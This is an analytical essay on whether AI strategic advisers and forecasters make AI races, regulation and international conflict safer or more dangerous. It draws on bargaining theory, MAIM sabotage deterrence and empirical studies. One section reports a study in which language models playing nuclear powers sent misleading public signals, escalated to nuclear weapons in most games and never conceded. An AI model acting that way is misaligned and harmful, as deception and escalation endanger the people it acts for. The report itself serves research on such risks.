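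Research taste would also help safety researchers, who likewise have more ideas than they can test and can lose months to a poor choice. Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* because they think safety research may have to be automated to keep up with the rest of AI research. On this view, a general improvement in taste would have benefits for safety as well as risks.

An equal speed-up for everyone can still do harm. Suppose that dangerous AI is 18 months away, a reliable alignment method is 24 months away, and a parliament needs 12 months to pass a safety law. If better taste doubles the speed of all AI research, dangerous AI arrives in 9 months and the alignment method in 12, which shortens the gap between them from six months to three. But parliament works no faster than before, so the law passes three months after dangerous AI arrives instead of six months before.

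The speed-up may also differ between areas of research. Taste is easiest to learn where experiments produce clear scores. Some safety research produces them, such as work on how often attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards, and Wen and colleagues' training data included such ideas. But nobody has a score for whether a model is hiding its real goals, or whether a method that works today will still work on a much more capable system. Wen and colleagues could collect 6,000 training examples from published results, while Baig and colleagues had ten researchers read, score, discuss and rescore 135 proposals and ended up with 92 comparisons they trusted.

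## Do cautious or reckless actors gain more from AI advice?

An AI adviser could leave people less safe even if it has no harmful goals and contributes nothing to AI research. Good advice probably reduces danger if a careful regulator gains more from it than a careless developer does, and probably increases danger if the developer gains more.

### The wisdom explosion

Chris Leong expects careful people to gain more than reckless ones. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024), which won third prize in the AI Impacts competition, he suggests that AI labs may be wrong to aim for an intelligence explosion and could instead aim for a "wisdom explosion", in which wiser systems help to make still wiser ones. This could happen inside a single AI, but Leong prefers a version in which several organisations cooperate and their staff and AI systems improve one another's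 judgment.

He thinks ordinary AI capability favours reckless people, because racing ahead brings them resources while responsible people are still working out how to act wisely. He gives four main reasons to expect the opposite from wisdom:

1. Reckless people want wisdom less, especially if pursuing it means giving up some capability.
2. They would be worse at building it. People are part of the system he has in mind, so their poor judgment would go into it ("garbage in, garbage out").
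3. They would be less likely to know what to do with it.
4. If they did use it, they might realise how foolish they had been. They might then delete the system, give it to somebody more responsible, or become more responsible themselves.

Reckless people probably don't want an AI that questions whether their goals are worth having, but they have ordinary reasons to want good judgment about everything else. A company that plans to skip its safety tests still wants to know what its rivals will release in the spring and how a court would rule if something went wrong.

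Poor judgment probably makes a wise system harder to build, since the builders have to recognise good advice before they can train a model to give it. But a reckless company can buy the system, copy it or steal it. Leong's own case against an intelligence explosion assumes that AI capabilities inevitably spread through open-source software, researchers who want to publish, and espionage. Wisdom tools would presumably spread in the same ways unless a few organisations kept them to themselves, which would be dangerous in other ways.

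Leong concedes that his third reason weakens as AI improves, because a capable system can suggest what its user should ask. He adds that a reckless user might ignore the suggestion.

He also admits that dividing people into the "responsible & wise" and the "irresponsible & unwise" is a simplification. Responsibility and wisdom don't always go together, which matters because a chief executive may be shrewd about everything that affects his company and careless about what it does to everyone else. Such an executive would want good advice, recognise it and know how to use it, so only the fourth reason gives much hope in his case.

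Leong has since become less confident. In comments collected in *If this timeline is correct, what do you think people should do?*, he worries that most wisdom capabilities "might be acceleratory", though he wonders whether this matters if recursive self-improvement is happening anyway. Two criticisms of the wisdom explosion "deeply worry" him. One is that the plan would have been great for November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The other is that wisdom may also be a key bottleneck for AI capabilities. If it is, his first reason fails too, because the labs most eager to race would want wisdom as much as anyone.

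### Tools that help both sides

Forethought favours building tools for judgment early, but it is more cautious than Leong about who would benefit. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for "strategic awareness", meaning a good understanding of one's situation and what might happen next. One would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, with probabilities as good as the best human forecasters'. Another would simulate a proposed action hundreds of times and report what tended to follow. The third would automate the work of analysts who piece together public information, so anyone reading the news could see what a politician or company stood to gain from a statement.

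Forethought calls these tools "double-edged swords" that could help "unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". Its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but it describes this as a judgment call that people should revisit.

One of the two kinds of misuse that Forethought worries about is scheming, where people use the tools to plan things that benefit them at everyone else's expense. A chemical company that wanted to hide a leak could simulate how journalists would react to several hundred versions of its press statement and choose the one they lost interest in soonest. The journalists could run the same software, but they wouldn't know about the leak. Forethought acknowledges that people with private information would have a big advantage, and that automated analysis would give everyone more reason to be selective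 about what they reveal. It still expects the third tool to do more good than harm, but is not confident.

The other kind of misuse depends on money. If a tool gives much better answers with more computing power, the rich can forecast better than everyone else and outmanoeuvre them. Suppose a company spends a hundred times as much on each forecast as the agency that regulates it. The company's errors would be about 4% smaller than the agency's if every tenfold increase in spending made errors 2% smaller, but 36% smaller if every tenfold increase made them 20% smaller.

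Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth for strategic advice. The small forecasting model described earlier matched a much more expensive one, so paying more does not always buy a better forecast. This kind of misuse favours reckless people only when they have more money than whoever is supposed to restrain them, but a large AI company probably does have more money than most of its regulators.

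### Reckless by mistake or by preference

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The directors of the first company think the chance is 1%, but would cancel the release if they thought it was above 5%. They are reckless only because they underestimate the risk, so an adviser that convinces them of the true figure will stop them.

The directors of the second company already believe the chance is 10%. They are reckless by preference and would accept 20%, because they would get most of the profit and other people would suffer most of the harm. They learn nothing new from the forecast, but the adviser can help them find the most favourable regulator, answer critics and release the model before a rival does.

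Leong hopes that wisdom will reform people, and Goldhaber hopes that trusted advisers would prevent accidental catastrophes. Both hopes are reasonable for the first company. For the second company, the adviser would have to change what the directors want.

Better information does not always make people more careful, even when their only problem is a mistaken belief. A company might cancel a useful product because it thinks the risk is 10% when it is really 1%. With a good forecast, it would rightly go ahead.

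In practice, mistakes are often hard to tell from preferences. A director whose bonus depends on the release has an incentive to find fault with a forecast of 10%, and may sincerely believe the chance is 1% because he has never looked hard at the evidence. If Gooen is right that conflicts of interest cause many bad decisions, this kind of mistake is common. More accurate advice won't correct it unless something also makes the director listen.

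An AI adviser could question its user's aims as well as serve them. It might tell the second company's directors that most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the release, or it might refuse to help hide the risk. But the directors would probably then look for an adviser that did neither.

### People who hear only "go ahead"

A formula from *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the effect of selective listening. The paper looks at why people with AI advisers often do worse than they could. They may use too little of the advice or be unable to tell good advice from bad.

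Say that a person alone makes the right choice with probability h, and the AI with probability a. When they disagree, the person follows the AI's advice with probability R if it is right and W if it is wrong. If their errors are independent, the person with an adviser is right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − W) + (1 − h) × a × R

The three parts cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects bad advice, and where the person rightly gives in. Subtracting h gives the benefit of having the adviser:

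(1 − h) × a × R − h × (1 − a) × W

Advice helps people who often accept good corrections (a high R) and seldom abandon a good decision because of bad advice (a low W).

Now take a director who has to decide whether to go ahead with a series of projects, some safe and some dangerous. With invented numbers, he is right 60% of the time and his adviser 70%, for both kinds of project. If he wants to go ahead, he may accept any advice that says "go" and ignore any that says "wait". For the dangerous projects, R is then 0 and W is 1:

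| How the director treats advice | Dangerous projects he stops | Safe projects he allows |
|---|---|---|
| Has no adviser | 60% | 60% |
| Always follows it | 70% | 70% |
| Listens only to "go" | 42% | 88% |
| Listens only to "wait" | 88% | 42% |

The adviser is better than the director at spotting danger, yet the director stops fewer dangerous projects with the adviser than without it. He overrules every correct warning and sometimes drops justified doubts on the adviser's advice. Even with a perfect adviser, he would stop only 60% of dangerous projects, the same share as with no adviser. A very cautious director stops nearly all the dangerous projects, but he also loses most of the safe ones, and perhaps his customers.

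Real people fall between these extremes. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either a bold or a cautious portfolio written by an AI, and could change their own. About 81% did, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's portfolio, on average about halfway.

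People who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better than the AI's changed it as much as others did, but moved it less toward the AI's suggestion. They seem to resemble the stubborn director, but Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after people had decided, so some participants may have been justifying their choices.

Overall, about 37% of the difference between the bold and cautious advice showed up in people's final choices. The bold advice made people take more risk but did not detectably change their expected return for the risk they took. An adviser's attitude to risk can therefore influence how much risk its users take, and a reckless company could choose an adviser that shares its attitude.

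In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Delaney prefers AI whose reasoning people can check. That might help here, since someone who has to give up a profitable plan will want to know why. Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation with the portfolio, and it made no detectable difference to how much they followed the advice. However, a paragraph about a pension is a weak test of Delaney's idea.

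Warnings can work when people have no stake in ignoring them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had nothing to gain from any particular treatment, and they followed good and poor advice about equally. One version of the adviser listed treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, the share of decisions in favour of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so participants were perhaps too willing to obey a warning.

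### Small businesses in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya comes closest to testing Leong's claim that some people won't know what to do with good advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 people who ran small businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and computer shops. Half of them, chosen at random, got an adviser built on GPT-4 that answered each question they sent over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, of a kind people rarely read.

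On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to profits and revenue over the following months, but its effect varied with how well the business had been doing. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those with the guide. Among the more successful owners, those with the adviser did about 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss, because its range of plausible values just includes zero, but the difference in effect between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

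The published version of Otis and colleagues' study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference between stronger and weaker owners to the advice they chose to act on, not to their questions or the answers they got. The first draft had attributed it to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, weaker owners were more likely to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which cost them money without fixing what was wrong. Stronger owners were more likely to adapt the advice to their own business. One used it to plan for power cuts, and another started selling gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

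So the weaker owners knew what to ask but were worse at choosing among the nearly two dozen suggestions that the average owner received. This supports a slightly different version of Leong's third reason, in which people with poor judgment go wrong after they receive the advice.

AI has had the opposite effect in some other jobs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers, and the most experienced workers sometimes gave worse answers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such studies, suggests that novices gain when AI helps them from moment to moment, while experts gain when it takes over routine work and leaves them the hard cases.

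The Kenyan adviser was also available whenever people wanted help, and the weaker owners still did worse. The more important difference is probably that a support worker can send the AI's reply as it stands, while a business owner has to choose a suggestion and carry it out. People who get advice on when to release a model or how to regulate one are in a position much more like the business owner's.

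### Forecasting with an assistant

Results from forecasting experiments are more mixed. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer six questions about future events with an AI's help. People with an assistant based on a leading model of the time were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This was true even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The researchers had expected less skilled forecasters to gain more, but found no consistent evidence of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment can't show why the assistants helped.

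A smaller experiment suggests that the way people use the AI matters more than whether they have it. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), Vivienne Ming had people forecast events that others were betting on at Polymarket, an online prediction market. She then sorted those who had an AI by how they had worked with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and answering 50% to every question would get 25:

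| How people made their forecasts | Number of people | Average error score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly took the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The AI models scored 5.5 on average without human help, and the market scored 3.5. People who used the AI to check their own guess did worse than people who had no AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming thinks they used it to reinforce their first idea instead of challenging it, which is roughly what the director in the example does when he listens only to "go".

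The nine who did best scored much higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's points of view. A test of general cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI, but not among people with it. These results are the best evidence for Leong's view, since reckless people are presumably less humble than cautious ones.

But Ming's study is a pilot, and she presents it as one. She sorted participants after the fact, and they worked in teams of three, so each group of nine may reflect only a few separate discussions. Humility about one's own forecasts is also different from concern for others, and a fraudster who welcomes criticism of his plans will end up with better ones.

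Ming also gave 30 people a small model that asked them questions instead of giving answers. About 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those who had ordinary models. But people who would otherwise have copied the answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at one or two out of ten. People would probably be even less satisfied with an adviser that questioned their goals.

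### From shopkeepers to laboratories

These experiments compared stronger businesses with weaker ones, or people who used AI in different ways, but none compared cautious people with reckless ones. The Kenyan result suggests that open-ended advice helps people who are already good at choosing between plans, whatever those plans are for. If so, a competent company that chooses to be reckless would gain more than a well-meaning but understaffed ministry.

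Laboratories have other advantages over ministries, since their staff use AI all day and can run an AI adviser for as long as they like on their own chips. Forethought expects the main early users of its tools to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. It adds that an organisation will adopt a tool only if some person or group inside it stands to benefit and will risk their reputation on it. The head of sales has an obvious reason to support an adviser that finds customers. An adviser that keeps recommending delay would also need a supporter, perhaps the head of safety, who may have less influence.

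Skill may matter less as models improve. The Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4, which is now very old. A current model could ask about the business first, leave out generic suggestions and warn an owner that a price cut would wipe out the profit. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a later article by the same researchers, attributes the weaker owners' losses to their inability to filter out generic or misleading advice. A better adviser would give them less of it to filter. That would help the overworked officials more than the laboratory, which already has people who can filter advice. Users' willingness to hear bad news, which a better model doesn't supply, would then matter more than their skill.

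An organisation can partly make up for its leaders' unwillingness to listen, which a shopkeeper working alone can't easily do. A laboratory's board could arrange to receive the adviser's warnings directly, as well as the managers who want to release the model, and require the managers to answer each warning in writing before the release. A regulator could demand the same. The managers could still overrule the adviser, but they could no longer simply ignore its warnings, and if they were reckless by preference, the board would have a much better chance of finding out.

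## Does better forecasting prevent conflict between rivals or cause it?

Better forecasts can help two rivals find a deal, and they can also give one of them a reason to attack. If two governments agree about who would win a war today, they can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If they also agree that one of them will be much stronger in two years, the other may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

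### Room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins, so they would do better to agree to the likely result beforehand, without fighting. When they do fight, something must have stopped them from reaching that agreement.

In a numerical example of his model, countries A and B both want a territory worth 1. War would reduce each country's payoff by 0.1, and the winner would take the whole territory. If A's chance of winning is p, A expects p − 0.1 from fighting and will accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − 0.1, so it will let A have any share smaller than p + 0.1. Every division that gives A between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 is therefore better than war for both.

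The rivals may fail to reach a settlement if they disagree about p, A's chance of winning a war. If A puts its chance at 0.8 and expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, it will refuse any share below 0.7. If B puts A's chance at only 0.4 and expects to lose the same amount, it will concede no more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. But if a forecaster they both trust puts A's chance at 0.6, A will accept anything above 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.7. They can then settle at 0.6 and avoid the losses of war.

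How often a shared forecast would work depends on why the rivals disagreed. Leaders may believe their own patriotic speeches, or their analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because wars are complicated. A good shared forecast could correct both kinds of error. But if one side knows something the other doesn't, a forecast based on public information may not help.

Fearon suspected that complexity may cause more of these disagreements than military secrets do. If an opponent refuses to back down, a rational leader should wonder whether the opponent is stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had lowered their estimate of their chances of victory for this reason, though they often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. An AI adviser could easily make revising the estimated chances of victory a routine part of its forecasts.

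Agreeing about strength does not always prevent war, because A may not know how costly war would be for B. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. A can safely demand 0.7. If A demands 0.9, B will give in if its cost is high and fight if its cost is low. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 from the larger demand. A therefore does slightly better by demanding 0.9 and accepting a 40% chance of war.

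B could announce that it is willing to fight, but it would say that whether or not it was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A forecaster that could tell bluster from a real threat would have been very valuable that month.

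### When both sides see the balance shifting

The same forecaster can also create a motive for war. Suppose A and B both learn from it that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today but will rise to 0.9, and that the prize is worth 1 now and 10 later, or 11 in total. A war today would decide who gets the prize in both periods, and each side would lose a tenth of the total, or 1.1, by fighting.

B has a 0.4 chance of winning today, so it expects 0.4 × 11 − 1.1 = 3.3 from fighting now. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it now is all of the present prize, worth 1. Later, A could get 0.8 of the remaining prize by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves B with at most 0.2 of that prize, which is worth 10, so B gets at most 2. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.0 to B, less than the 3.3 it expects from fighting, so B attacks.

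A would make concessions to avoid this, since it expects only 5.5 from a war today. If it gave B the present prize and promised it 3 of the later 10, B would get 4 and A would get 7, which is better than war for both. But once A is stronger it can get 8 by fighting, and B has no reason to believe that it will settle for 7. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack later.

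Without the forecast, B would have expected A's chance to stay at 0.6. B's share would then be between 0.3 and 0.5 in each period, or between 3.3 and 5.5 in total, so B would have had no reason to attack.

Fairly small changes in the forecast can change B's decision:

| A's later chance of winning | Most B can get from peace | What B gets if A later takes all it can | What B expects from fighting now |
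|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Both peace columns assume that A gives B the whole prize now. If A would be as generous as possible later, B has a reason to attack only when A's later chance of winning is above 0.87. That threshold falls to 0.67 if A would take all it could, as in Fearon's own version.

A forecaster that exaggerates a rival's growth could therefore cause a needless war, and the more capable models in Merrill and colleagues' tests tended to make that mistake. If A's chance would really rise only to 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 might convince B to attack A when the two could have made a deal.

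A good forecast can also show A how much of its future strength it has to give up. If A could limit its later chance to 0.8 in a way that B could check, B could get up to 4 from peace and A would still get at least 7. For this reason, countries that gained territory in older European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A country leading in AI could give its rivals access to its models or chips, but they might worry that it would cut them off later.

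The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they also hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon, more cautious than Taylor, thinks the fear made them more willing to risk a war but probably would not have caused one by itself.

### Public forecasts and private ones

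Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russia's leaders and most European observers expected Russia to win any war between the two countries. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders had learned a great deal from their spies about Russia's weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia was confident in its strength and refused.

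Japan might have avoided the war by explaining why it was likely to do well. But Russia would not have believed boasts about the Japanese army, and Japan's war plan would have worked less well once Russia knew it. A public forecast would probably have made matters worse, because anyone who relied on public information in 1904 would have favoured Russia to win.

A private forecast can also rule out a deal that was possible before. If A and B both put A's chance of winning a war at 0.6, they can agree to give A anything between 0.5 and 0.7 of what they're disputing. An AI then finds a plan of attack that raises A's chance to 0.85. A now wants at least 0.75, but B still offers at most 0.7, and A can't justify its demand without revealing the plan.

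Knowledge of weak points is dangerous even when both sides have it. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A would win with a chance of 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.5 if B did. A then needs more than 0.65 of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack, but B will attack if A receives more than 0.6. Both would still prefer peace to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often rules out every deal, but this advantage leaves fewer possible deals, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

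Forecasts about today's balance of power, the cost of a war or how much each side cares about the dispute probably reduce the risk of conflict between rivals who both trust them. Forecasts of a coming shift in power, or of how well a surprise attack would work, probably increase that risk. A forecast that only one side can see is riskier than a shared one, though it can still prevent a war if that side learns it would lose.

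Forethought hopes that wide access to its proposed tools will have a calming effect. If many people have similar analyses, it says, manipulating the story or exploiting what others don't know becomes much harder. This is a good argument for sharing forecasts, as long as the best ones don't go only to whoever can pay the most. But sharing forecasts doesn't solve the commitment problem, because B attacks in the example above even though A and B have read the same forecast.

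### How good AI forecasts have become

Both sides in a dispute can now get very good forecasts from AI. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before.

Metaculus, the platform that runs the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) covers questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

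These contests are a weaker guide to forecasts about war because both teams can look up most of the relevant facts. A government that wants to know whether its rival's secret AI project will succeed in two years has few facts and no similar case to learn from. Forethought also warns that past frequencies are often least useful for the most important questions.

AI may therefore become reliable at judging the present balance, where public facts help a good deal, before it becomes reliable at predicting how the balance will shift. That would be fortunate if governments knew which forecasts to trust.

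### Deterrence by sabotage

The only country with superintelligence could gain a far larger advantage than A does in the example. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), argues that rivals would sabotage such a country's project rather than wait to see how the country behaved. The attacks might begin with hacking and could end with missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds.

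In terms of Fearon's model, sabotage gives B a less destructive alternative to war. B doesn't need to conquer A if it can keep A's chance of winning a war from rising to 0.9. If A expects sabotage, it may not start the project.

This deterrence requires countries to know about their rivals' projects. A country has little reason to hold back unless it thinks its rivals would notice a bid for superintelligence, and the rivals have to be able to tell such a bid from a data centre that runs chatbots. But a spy who learns where the computers are and what software they use has also learned how to attack them. A spy with access to the model might steal it, which would speed up the race that MAIM is meant to slow.

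Jason Ross Arnold thinks governments would learn what they need to know too late or get it wrong. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips and data centres are easy to count but don't show when a laboratory has found a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. A government could also see a rival buy many chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. Arnold fears that each side might attack because it expects the other to.

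Better monitoring would reduce false alarms, but it could also make governments readier to act on the alarms they got. Imagine that there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a country's monitoring system is right 90% of the time whether or not the rival is close. An alarm then means only a 32% chance that the danger is real. If the system is right 99% of the time, an alarm means an 84% chance:

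| When the government attacks | Chance of an attack, 90% accurate monitoring | Chance of an attack, 99% accurate monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| At every alarm | 14% | 6% |
| Only if the danger is more likely than not | 0% | 6% |

A government that is quick to attack does so less often if it has the better forecasting system. A cautious government with the poorer system never attacks, because even an alarm doesn't convince it, but an alarm from the better system makes it confident enough to act. Some people would count that attack as a success if the rival really was about to gain lasting control over everyone, but it would still be an attack on a nuclear power.

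Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that rivals could threaten to sabotage only projects that use the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, and leave a country free to develop AI in safer ways. A country that defied the threat would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres.

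That answer is reasonable if rivals can see when somebody crosses the line, but this is already hard to see. A foreign government would need access to a laboratory's private records to know when the research there had stopped needing people. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that the last stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

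Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have also argued that governments may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, because intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. If governments do lack this foresight, their short-sightedness is currently preventing some sabotage, and AI advisers with good strategic judgment could make sabotage more likely.

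Hendrycks and Khoja think most of the criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, reaches a similar conclusion from Fearon's model and argues that commitment problems are likely to be the greater danger. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want warnings, graduated responses and inspections to replace unplanned attacks, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspectors. Inspections would do the most good because they can show a worried country that its rival has not crossed the line, and they might also make promises not to cross it believable.

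Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If a country's AI projects would survive an attack, its rivals gain less by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that some kinds of protection could have the opposite effect, because a rival that expects to lose its power to stop a project next year may decide to stop it this year. Protecting hospitals and power grids seems likely to calm rivals, but protecting a laboratory that is automating AI research could easily alarm them.

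### Language models in a nuclear crisis

All these arguments assume that governments would use a good forecast sensibly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested what language models do with their own forecasts in a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the other two six times and itself once.

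On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a real action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one by accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended.

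At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
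| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Better forecasting did not lead to peace in these games. Claude predicted its opponents' actions most accurately, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. It won all six of its games without a deadline, largely by predicting how far its opponents would go and then going further. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in those games, and its opponents learned that they could safely exploit this.

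Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, using tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Its opponents did not anticipate the change. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and suspected that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Claude had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved when it had time to wait, and wrongly expected the same behaviour when it was about to lose.

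Preventive reasoning appeared in every game about a rising power and a declining one, but the instructions had told the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again". The games therefore show that models readily act on such a warning, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Territory generally moved towards whichever side had taken the more aggressive action, and a big enough lead ended the game, so conceding usually brought a player closer to defeat. The players could make statements but had no direct way to divide the territory by treaty, which is the solution in Fearon's model. Still, the rules did not force anyone to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns.

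Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three he tested. He cites earlier work that found similar tendencies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) saw several models escalate in simplified conflicts, and the models tested by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Mazarr's informal exercises also fit this pattern, as the models recognized the danger of escalation but drifted into it anyway. These results are better evidence about what models do when they play a leader than about what they would recommend to a real one, who could ask for a way out.

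A fairer test of AI advisers would also let the players propose a division of the territory. Researchers could give both sides the same forecast in some games and separate forecasts in others, and vary whether the forecasts include a coming shift in power. If Fearon is right, shared forecasts of the current balance of power should produce more treaties, and forecasts of a large shift should produce more early attacks unless the players can make binding promises.

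## Can good advice to each racer still produce a dangerous race?

Two AI developers who would never attack each other can still endanger everyone by racing. Each may have an honest, well-informed adviser who is right that its own client should race, even though both clients would do better if neither raced.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose developers A and B each have to choose between pausing work on a risky new model and racing ahead. If both pause, they have time to make the model safe, and each gets a result worth 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that pauses while the other races gets nothing. Everything then depends on what the lone racer gets. Here it gets 5 (A's payoff comes first):

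| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's adviser recommends racing because A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. B's adviser recommends racing for the same reason, so each developer ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither adviser has made a mistake, so cleverer advisers would give the same advice.

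Now suppose the lone racer's rushed model has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth nothing. A prize of 5 is then worth only 3 on average:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should now pause if B will pause, and race if B will race. This game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above two-thirds.

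Advice can therefore prevent a race by correcting a false belief that winning is worth 5, or by giving each developer good reason to expect the other to pause. If winning really is worth 5, the correct advice is to race. Better advice could start a race between two developers who were pausing only because they underestimated the value of winning.

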